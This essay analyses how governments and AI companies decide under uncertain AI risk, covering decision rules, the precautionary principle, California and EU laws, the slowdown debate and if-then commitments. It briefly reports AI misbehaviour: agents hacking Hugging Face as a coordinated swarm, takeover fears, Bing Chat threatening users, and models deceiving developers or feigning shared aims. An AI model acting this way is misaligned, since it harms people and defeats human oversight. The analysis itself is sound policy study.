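Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, selects the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best one available. If the true probability is 1%, adopting the safeguard costs 2 and averts an expected loss of 0.1, a regret of 1.9. If it is 50%, going without the safeguard saves 2 but adds an expected loss of 5, a regret of 3. Going without has the larger maximum regret, so this rule also favours the safeguard.

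In a choice like this one, minimax regret favours acting whenever the midpoint of the range is above the break-even point. The midpoint of a 1–35% range is 18%, so a government using minimax regret would reject the safeguard, while one using the worst-case rule would still adopt it. If the government can adopt part of the safeguard for a proportionate cost and benefit, it minimises its largest possible regret by adopting about 61%.

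Strangely, adding an option can change the decision under this rule even if that option isn't chosen. With a range of 1–35%, minimax regret rejects the safeguard. Suppose a bigger programme is also available, which costs 4 and averts 20. At 35% it would have a net gain of 3, so the largest regret from doing nothing rises from 1.5 to 3. The largest regret is 3.8 for the bigger programme and still 1.9 for the original safeguard, which is now the lowest of the three. Adding the bigger programme has therefore changed the choice from doing nothing to the original safeguard.

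Under Truman Bewley's 1986 rule, one choice beats another only if it is better at every probability in the range. The safeguard is worse at 1% and better at 50%, so the rule favors neither choice. Bewley suggested that people in this position stick with what they are already doing. A government without the safeguard would then continue without it, while a government that already had it would keep it, even if both had the same evidence.

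Unanimity is more useful for sorting a list of proposals. With this range, everyone should support a measure whose break-even probability is below 1% and oppose one whose break-even probability is above 50%. People need to settle their disagreement about probabilities only for the measures in between.

The decision theorist Brian Hill adds that the range should depend on the stakes, because the more there is to lose, the more confidence a decision-maker should have in a belief before relying on it. Suppose a minister thinks the probability is probably between 25% and 35%, but is very confident only that it is between 1% and 50%. For a small trial in one agency, she can use the narrow range. All of it is above the break-even probability of 20%, so she should run the trial. A national law whose costs and benefits are both a thousand times larger has the same break-even probability, but for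 that decision she should use the wide range. It extends both below and above 20%, so she needs one of the other rules to decide.

Hill's rule reflects the sensible part of Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism. A 25% probability based on thousands of car accidents and a 25% probability based on a hunch should not have equal weight in an important decision, even though an ordinary expected-value calculation treats them the same. But the rule doesn't imply that the minister should wait, because leaving a serious danger alone is also a high-stakes decision. It also doesn't specify how much confidence is enough, which depends on how cautious she wants to be.

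### The precautionary principle

Governments have a rule for dangers they cannot quantify, called the precautionary principle. The UN's Rio Declaration of 1992 states that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is modest, since it only rules out waiting for proof. Stronger versions require governments to restrict an activity that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

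The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear* that the strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Banning genetically modified crops might protect an ecosystem, but it might also leave people hungry. He thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers, especially new and vivid ones, and overlook the dangers of the opposite choice.

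Stephen Gardiner replied in 2006 with a narrower principle. He argued that people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about the gains they give up, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He adapted these conditions from the philosopher John Rawls and added that the threats must be realistic, which rules out invented scenarios.

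These conditions fit some AI policies better than others. A developer that delays a model by a month to test whether it helps people make pathogens gives up little, and the outcome it guards against is unacceptable. A long halt fits badly because it could delay medical treatments that many people care about a great deal, and its own worst outcome might also be unacceptable if it let a reckless developer take over. People who expect every major developer to comply will disagree with that last point.

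Daniel Steel argues in a 2015 book that a precaution must pass the test used to justify it. If a government halts AI because it is scientifically plausible that AI would cause a catastrophe, it must also ask whether the halt is equally likely to pass that test as a cause of catastrophe. If so, the same argument rules out the halt, and the government should look for a different precaution or require stronger evidence of harm from both AI and the halt. Among the precautions that pass, Steel would choose the less costly ones.

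Requiring some evidence answers the charge that the principle forbids everything, because it usually allows at least one option. It also makes the principle much less radical, since people have to compare the evidence for harms on both sides and consider the costs, which is much of what Sunstein wanted. He also accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people consider what the precautions cost.

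### Planning for both early and late arrival

People who disagree about when transformative AI will arrive can still look for plans that do tolerably well whatever the date. The philosopher Toby Ord recommends this in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks the long-running disagreement among experts should lead most people to spread their credence over many years. His own median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance of arrival between 3 and 100 years from now.

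Ord points out that even Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of early dates, spread his forecast over a wide range of dates. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo gave AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work a 28% chance of arriving in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

Ord compares an official who picks whichever date suits her to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year but carries on as normal because the experts also think it may not erupt.

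He suggests hedging by giving early arrival more attention than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be less prepared for it. Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance, and a dollar spent preparing for it does three times as much good if it happens as a dollar spent preparing for late arrival does if that happens. Multiplying each probability by the relative benefit gives a weight of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for late arrival. If each doubling of spending on either case adds the same benefit as the last, the best split is in proportion to these weights, so about 43% of the budget should go to early arrival.

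Ord thinks governments do too little of this, but people who already work on AI safety may do too much. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, a different source of advanced chips and much angrier voters, so a plan that depends on today's politics could be useless. Some of the most valuable work, such as founding a research field or training students, also takes years to produce results. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that takes five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. To be equally worthwhile, it needs to be only 1.25 times as valuable as something that has an effect immediately.

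That conclusion depends heavily on the forecast. The top of Lifland and colleagues' range is a 65% chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. If such AI would make the book pointless, the book would have to be almost three times as valuable at that probability. Ord also accepts that safety work may be worth more now than later, because fewer people are doing it now. His advice is still sound for a whole community, where some people can write books while others prepare for next year.

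Sarma and colleagues reach a similar position for governments. They set out the argument that preparing too much is a smaller mistake than preparing too little, and then the case against relying on it. Premature rules can discourage research without anyone ever knowing what was lost, and vague appeals to catastrophe can be used to justify almost any expense. They recommend beginning with measures that are useful on any timeline, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. They want officials to label other policies as dependent on when AI arrives, including strict near-term safety requirements, which are based on an early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which is based on a later one. Even waiting takes preparation, since a government needs years to set up the laws and training programmes that would help displaced workers.

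Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that suit a range of estimates, but they say a policy should be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. This is a much stricter test than Sarma and colleagues use. Fire insurance would fail it, because nobody would insure a house that could not burn. The test is good for choosing what to do first but poor for deciding what to leave out, because a government that applied it consistently would never pay for a measure whose only benefit was protection against AI catastrophe, whatever the probability.

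A robust measure, one that works tolerably in every case, may still be far from enough in the worst case. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their preparations would not be ready if AI arrived in the next few years, so they would start immediately with whatever governments can do quickly. Zvi sets a stricter standard in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He rejects any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that fails without a fallback if the crucial events come later. However, he has not seen a plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027.

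## How governments act on incomplete evidence

Governments rarely publish the probability at which they would act on AI. They argue about whether there is enough evidence for a law, and any law that passes contains a trigger, such as an amount of computing power, that determines which companies must comply. To find out how much evidence a government required, one has to look at what the law makes those companies do.

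### The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy"

In AI policy, people often use "evidence-based" to mean that a government should wait for good evidence of harm before it restricts anything. In 2024, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors made a careful version of this argument, writing that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high standard of evidence.

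*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that too high a standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. AI companies know the most about their own models and have little reason to disclose problems. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023. It did no real damage, but Microsoft never published a report on the choices behind the behaviour. Lawyers advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the documents in court. If a government won't require disclosure until it has evidence of harm, a company can delay the requirement for years by disclosing nothing.

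Most existing evidence is about harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Those flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed, because a shuttle with a one-in-twenty chance of exploding on each flight would have a 63% chance of surviving nine.

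Industries have also used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and in 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. Casper and colleagues put these statements next to a 2024 letter against a California AI bill and invite readers to guess which is which. They describe similar delays over acid rain and the ozone layer.

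The resemblance is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence, but it doesn't show that they're wrong, because people with good reasons to wait use the same words. In all these cases, the danger also turned out to be real. In 1977 American regulators proposed a ban on the sweetener saccharin after it caused cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label while research continued. Scientists later found that the rats' cancers came from a process that doesn't occur in people, and the label came off in 2000.

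That compromise is close to what Casper and colleagues recommend. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing information.

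They propose fifteen such measures. For example, developers would have to register their most advanced models, document their computing power and security, let outsiders assess the risks, and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would get legal protection, and courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count, as of February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of the measures, and the United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute for studying AI.

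Casper and colleagues are right that a registration form is a small burden, but some of their other measures are more burdensome. A process rule that makes a company wait for an outside assessment before a release works partly as a restriction. Reports are also useful only if somebody reads them and might act differently as a result, so a government that requires risk assessments needs staff who can understand them.

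Since 2024 the two sides have moved closer together. Bommasani was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had requested. The report rejects the idea that only observed harm counts as evidence, and supports also using simulations, historical comparisons and tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. It recommends disclosure rules, whistleblower protections, third-party assessments and a system for reporting harm after release, most of which are on the list of fifteen. In *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and a larger group likewise argued that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it.

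Both sides would make companies disclose more now, and would require more evidence for a ban than for disclosure. They disagree about how much more, and about how far to trust the industry. Bommasani and colleagues want to build on companies' expertise and have outsiders verify their claims. Casper and colleagues see the industry's influence on research as a main reason the evidence is biased, and they complain that five of the 2024 article's authors had business ties that it did not list.

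### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

California has had to choose between a restriction and a disclosure rule. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon the model helped to make, or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million of damage.

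SB 1047's ban on risky releases put it well towards the restrictive end of the scale. The ban didn't specify how probable a harm had to be, so a court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, perhaps by weighing the danger against the burden of preventing it, as Judge Hand did in the barge case.

Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill in a letter that Casper and colleagues quote, writing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models caused mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". But he agreed with the bill's author that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He mainly objected that the bill sorted models by size and cost, when a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people were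 using a model for anything risky. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security.

Lofgren and Newsom were asking for different evidence. In the break-even formula, Lofgren questioned p, the probability of the harm, while Newsom mostly questioned r, the share of the harm that the law would prevent. A study showing that AI was more dangerous than people thought would address Lofgren's objection but not Newsom's.

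A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, describe their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers and allows the state to fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. It does not forbid releasing a dangerous model or require an outside audit.

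SB 53 still uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even though Newsom had complained about sorting models by size, but it requires disclosure where SB 1047 would have imposed restrictions. A crude threshold is much easier to defend in a disclosure law. If it catches nine harmless models for every dangerous one, nine companies have to do some unnecessary paperwork under SB 53, whereas under SB 1047 they might have faced delays or lawsuits over useful products.

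### Triggers in New York, Illinois and the EU

New York followed a similar course with its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed would have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The New York law gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Bommasani and colleagues report that Illinois legislators were considering requiring companies to publish safety plans and undergo annual third-party audits. An audit is more intrusive than a disclosure rule, but it lets a state check whether a company's disclosures are true.

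The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold, presuming that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer can try to show that it doesn't, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the list because of their abilities or number of users. The developer of a listed model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. The Commission can also restrict a model or make the developer withdraw it, so the Act is more restrictive than SB 53.

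| Law | What triggers the main duties | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in training costs | Plan for safety, pay for audits, and not release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish safety plans and risk assessments, and report incidents |
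| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same as SB 53 | Much the same, with faster incident reports |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the Commission | Test models, reduce their risks and report incidents |

A big advantage of computing power as a trigger is that developers can estimate it before training starts. A computing threshold also excludes nearly all small companies and university laboratories. Casper and colleagues think computing power may be the only workable measure until governments have agencies that can evaluate models well. But it measures the effort that went into a model, not what the model can do, and effort is becoming a less reliable guide to capability. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) points out that many recent gains have come from further training after the main run and from letting models compute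 for longer before they answer. A rule based only on the scale of training will miss some of these gains.

A fixed threshold also becomes less effective as AI development becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a level that took 10²⁶ operations this year would take about 10²⁵ in two years and less than 4 × 10²⁴ in three. The last figure is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advise governments to plan for changing the measure as well as the number.

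Revenue is a worse guide to danger. A revenue threshold spares small businesses some requirements, but a start-up with no revenue but billions from investors could train a model as capable as the market leader's. SB 53 would still require that start-up to publish basic information and report incidents, but not to publish a safety plan.

A model can also be dangerous before its developer releases it. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on an unreleased model, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. Most of the EU's duties concern models that a company puts on the market. SB 53 also covers internal use, but it counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A government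 that wants early evidence needs reports of near misses, many of which these definitions exclude.

A trigger based on what a model can do would reflect the danger better than one based on counting operations, but abilities are much harder to measure. AI companies already set ability thresholds for themselves, and Xavier recommends that public bodies also decide in advance which abilities or incidents would lead to tighter controls.

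### Preparations that pay under many forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a basis for policy. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, recommends making society more resilient. They expect AI to change the economy over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work, so governments would have time to notice and correct problems. They would strengthen the possible targets of AI-enabled attacks rather than try to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because that restriction fails as soon as anyone else obtains the technology. They also want more technical experts in government and better reporting of incidents.

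Suppose a hospital can buy a backup computer system for 1 unit, and the system would prevent half of a loss of 10 units from a cyberattack. The purchase breaks even if the chance of an attack is 20%. If ordinary criminals already bring that chance to 25%, the hospital should buy the system whatever it thinks about AI. If they bring it to 15%, AI needs to add only 5 percentage points for the purchase to break even. The hospital therefore doesn't need to settle most of the argument about AI, because other dangers already justify most of the cost.

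Building resilience works for cyberattacks, disease outbreaks and fraud, which people would have to deal with anyway, but it can take years. If hospitals needed five years to install backup systems, the plan would suit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of gradual change but would be of little use against an AI that could attack them all next year. Resilience also means being able to recover, which is a sensible aim for a bank or a hospital. But if AI systems took control of governments and armies, there might be nobody left who could organise the recovery.

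Whether resilience is enough depends on how fast the change comes, which forecasters dispute. AI might speed up the preparations, for example by finding and repairing weaknesses in software, but defenders would still have to install the repairs before attackers found the same weaknesses.

### The argument over slowing down

In autumn 2026 the dispute moved from disclosure to the pace of AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already written in June that disclosure was not enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) explained that his company and other safety advocates had concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and data about jobs because the radical effects of AI were not yet visible. These measures kept options open and "felt like all that was possible".

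Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by infecting computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

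Amodei asked each leading company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. He asked companies in democratic countries to agree, with help from their governments, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He also asked democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, including China's. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these requests into an outline for legislation, including "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

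The essays make a stronger case about the speed of AI progress than about its danger. METR's later study supports Amodei's claim that progress at Anthropic had accelerated, at least on tasks with clear answers. But in his warning about the internet, he says what a swarm could do without saying how likely that is, or how likely it would have to be for slowing down to be worthwhile. One can roughly estimate his threshold from his 2025 remark, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) repeats, that there is a 1 in 4 chance of AI going "really, really badly". If slowing down halved that chance, it would be worth doing as long as it did less than an eighth as much harm as AI going that badly would. Because Amodei also thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, he must regard a delay to those cures as a large part of the harm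 from slowing down.

His reason for opposing a slowdown in 2023 is more useful than his probability. He thought the models were too weak to deceive people or to act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. In the formula, r has risen as well as p. Someone who accepts everything he says about the danger could still dispute the value of extra time if they think safety researchers would not use it well.

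Paul Christiano made a more urgent case in his November lectures. He sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from the same month, he estimated about a one-in-three chance that AI developers will produce superintelligence within a year if they don't slow down, and he put the risk of a takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%.

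Paul Christiano said two recent developments had changed his mind about the speed of AI progress: METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace, and how well AI now did research in computer science and mathematics (quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). He argued that AI had brought more advances in mathematics in October than in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asked what would happen if AI research went the same way, though he acknowledged that it is messier and needs more computing power for experiments. These differences matter because a computer can often check a proof, but nobody has a comparable way to check whether a new training method will produce a safe model.

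Christiano told his audience that he had no quantitative model or reference class for his estimates, and that any figure was somebody's subjective opinion (Christiano and Wiblin). Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a government can't restrict anyone on that basis. Yet his figures imply a rough threshold for acting. If he supports a pause at a 10% risk of takeover, and a pause would halve that risk, he must think the pause would do less than 5% as much harm as a takeover. Because he describes a takeover as the end of human self-determination, even a very damaging pause could meet that condition.

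The pause he wants has a condition for ending it. Companies would stop making their training methods more efficient until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. He fears that if a company built a dangerous model and then tried to hold it back, China could steal it, and the company could no longer afford to slow down. Better security now would therefore keep the option of stopping later. This is the best part of his case, because it depends less on the one-in-three figure. A company with secrets that a foreign government could use has reason to protect them even if superintelligence is ten years away. (Whether it should stop its research until then does depend on the figure.)

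Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar asked for more. In September they introduced a bill to ban superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until there are federal safety rules, and create a department to oversee the technology. Common Dreams quotes Sanders citing AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Sanders then asked whether, if some leading scientists are worried about a catastrophe, we shouldn't do "everything in our power to prevent it". Hinton's estimate is a much better argument for the bill than that question. Taken literally, the question sets the threshold for acting close to zero and would justify any measure against any danger that worried a few eminent people.

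A person can also want a pause without expecting an AI takeover. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Casper says he now supports a pause, which goes well beyond the process rules in his 2025 paper. He is relatively unworried about extinction and more concerned that a handful of companies will hold too much power.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. AP adds that he sees the industry as critical to global competition and an engine of the American stock market. His argument also rests on a forecast, since it would hardly matter who won if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. Trump and Amodei both expect AI to be enormously important, but Trump sees losing the lead as the main danger of delay. If losing to China would be as bad as the harm that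 a slowdown prevents, then no probability of that harm is high enough to justify a slowdown.

The main question is therefore whether America would lose its lead by slowing down, and Trump's slogan is not evidence that it would. Alberto thinks China is too far behind to catch up. Amodei would keep the controls on chip exports, and Christiano is more worried about theft than about Chinese research. But an agreement with China looks difficult. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and keep America's monopoly. The two governments have at least agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which costs little and requires far less trust than a joint slowdown.

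Some critics object to Amodei's role more than to his forecast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative argues that pacing would create a cartel because only rich companies could afford to comply. It also says that Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from competition law a ruse.

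This shows that a slowdown run by the companies could have drawbacks that Amodei has reason to play down, such as higher prices and fewer competitors, but not that the danger is small. Public rules would be less open to this objection than a private agreement, and Amodei says that regulation covering every leading American company would work best. People who agree with the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein would reject both approaches. Common Dreams also quotes her, and she says that there is no risk that superintelligence is coming and that the danger is the people who control the technology.

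### Federal action up to December 2026

Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that by early December the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI. In September, Trump and the heads of six large technology companies had signed an accord under which internal and external auditors assess safety, but its measures are largely voluntary, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. In effect, the administration treats the evidence as good enough to ask for audits but not to require them.

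The federal government has put more effort into stopping states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override some state laws. None of these later steps was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), and opponents dispute that the president or the commission has the power to override the states.

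The most important bill in Congress came from a Republican, Jay Obernolte, and a Democrat, Lori Trahan. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) described their first proposal in June. The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California. It would have stopped states from adding new requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would leave stricter state laws in force.

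Supporters of a single national standard say that companies can't easily follow fifty sets of rules, and that small businesses would suffer most. This concern is reasonable, but their main figure is weakly supported. The industry group CCIA estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast people would adopt AI. Anyone who wants strong evidence of harm before a state regulates should apply the same standard to the claimed savings before Congress overrides state laws.

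The length of the override matters too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a conference that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If Congress blocked state laws and then passed no strong law of its own, it would be relying on the slower forecasts. A federal minimum standard that states could exceed would be safer whether AI advances quickly or slowly, though companies would still face different rules in different states.

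*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Trump can still veto what they pass, and the new majority has not agreed on what it wants. Its members' proposals range from audits to the Sanders ban, and the party's leaders had not yet decided whether a special committee on AI should consider them.

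## How AI companies set and apply their own thresholds

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, but each company decides what goes into its plan. Since 2023 the leading companies have built such plans around capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which they say they will take specified measures.

### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer names a dangerous capability, a way to test for it, and the measures that must be in place if a model has it. If the measures aren't ready, the developer delays the model's release, or further development, until they are. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

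People who disagree about how likely a capability is to appear can still agree that a company should commit to testing for it and adding safeguards if it does. Suppose the tests cost 0.1 units and the safeguards cost 2. Someone who gives the capability a 5% chance of appearing expects the commitment to cost 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.2 units, because the company will probably never need the safeguards. Someone who gives it an 80% chance expects a cost of 1.7 units, but also expects protection against a danger she thinks is likely. They do have to agree that the capability would justify the safeguards if it appeared, which is harder when the safeguard is a ban on publishing a model's weights and one of them thinks open models do a lot of good.

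Karnofsky's worked example is about chemical and biological weapons. The dangerous capability is advising someone with a college education but no relevant expertise so well that, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, they would have a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer with such a model could release it only if even determined users would reliably fail to get this advice from it. The developer would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that couldn't do both should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, that probably means pausing development when warning signs appear.

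### Where each part can fail

A company can name only the dangers that someone has foreseen. Karnofsky admits that the most important risks may not be the ones people study today. He also thinks these commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, such as students coming to rely on chatbots.

The test is the hardest part to get right. Ideally, testers would see whether novices could make a weapon with the model's help, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers can instead ask novices to do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, but this is slow and expensive, so most tests have been much simpler, such as asking the model questions about biology. Testers may underestimate a model if they prompt it badly or don't give it the right tools, and overestimate it if it has memorised the answers. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by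 starting the measures when a model seems to be getting close to the capability.

The measures may not work as the company thinks. Anthropic uses classifiers, AI systems that monitor conversations for dangerous content, to stop people from getting help with weapons. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in these classifiers that it had not noticed at the time, and had to revise its earlier risk assessment.

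Finally, the company can change its promise. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels (ASL-4) by the time it reached the third (ASL-3). *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that when Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model in 2025, it had described the abilities that would call for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its board has to approve any changes.

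Karnofsky never expected voluntary promises to be enough, and wanted regulators to enforce the ones that worked. He suggested that, until then, companies include an escape clause letting them drop their commitments if a developer with no such commitments was close to building a more capable model. Each company has a good reason to want this clause, but if they all have one, a single reckless competitor could release them all from their commitments.

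*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause AI development if a model seemed to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things or come close, so the post concludes that companies should pause. That doesn't follow so directly, because people have also learned since 2020 how much harm such behaviour does in current models. But the post is right that people easily find reasons to change a condition once it has been met, which writing it down in advance was meant to prevent.

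### Danger shown or danger not ruled out

A company can adopt safeguards once it has shown that a model is dangerous, or adopt them unless it can rule the danger out. These standards often lead to different decisions, because simple tests are much better at ruling out a danger than at showing one.

Suppose testers initially think there is a 10% chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon. A model with this ability would pass a biology exam 99% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. The testers consider the ability "shown" if its probability is above 90% and "ruled out" if it is below 2%.

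| Result of the exam | Chance that the model is dangerous | Act once danger is shown | Act unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet taken | 10% | No | Yes |
| Fails | 0.3% | No | No |
| Passes | 15% | No | Yes |

No result on this exam would be enough to show danger. A company that waited for proof would have to run the slow laboratory studies and would have no extra safeguards until they were finished.

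The break-even formula can help a company choose between the standards. If the safeguards cost 1 and would prevent half of a loss of 100, they are worth having whenever the probability of that loss is above 2%, so the company should adopt them unless it can rule the danger out. The same standard would be a poor one for deciding whether to halt all development, because a halt costs far more.

Anthropic used the "not ruled out" standard for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In internal tests, the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on making biological weapons. According to Obsolete, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company's modelling suggested people might be able to use Claude to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but adopted them as a "precautionary and provisional"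 step because it couldn't clearly rule out the need. It said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as having "High" biological and chemical capability and switched on the safeguards for that level. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary.

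Both companies still released their products. The safeguards took computing power and staff time, and some biologists probably had trouble getting answers to legitimate questions. Anthropic's preparations had started much earlier. Karnofsky quotes the company as saying that its security and other safety teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 in time. But Anthropic could return to the lower level if later tests were reassuring, and it lost far less than it would have by withholding the model.

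These decisions were therefore sensible, but they are weak evidence of what either company would do if caution meant delaying a release. Anthropic had its safeguards ready, so it could admit that it hadn't ruled out the danger and still release the model on time. If the safeguards had been a year away, its staff would have been under much more pressure to conclude from the same test results that the model was safe.

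### Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy

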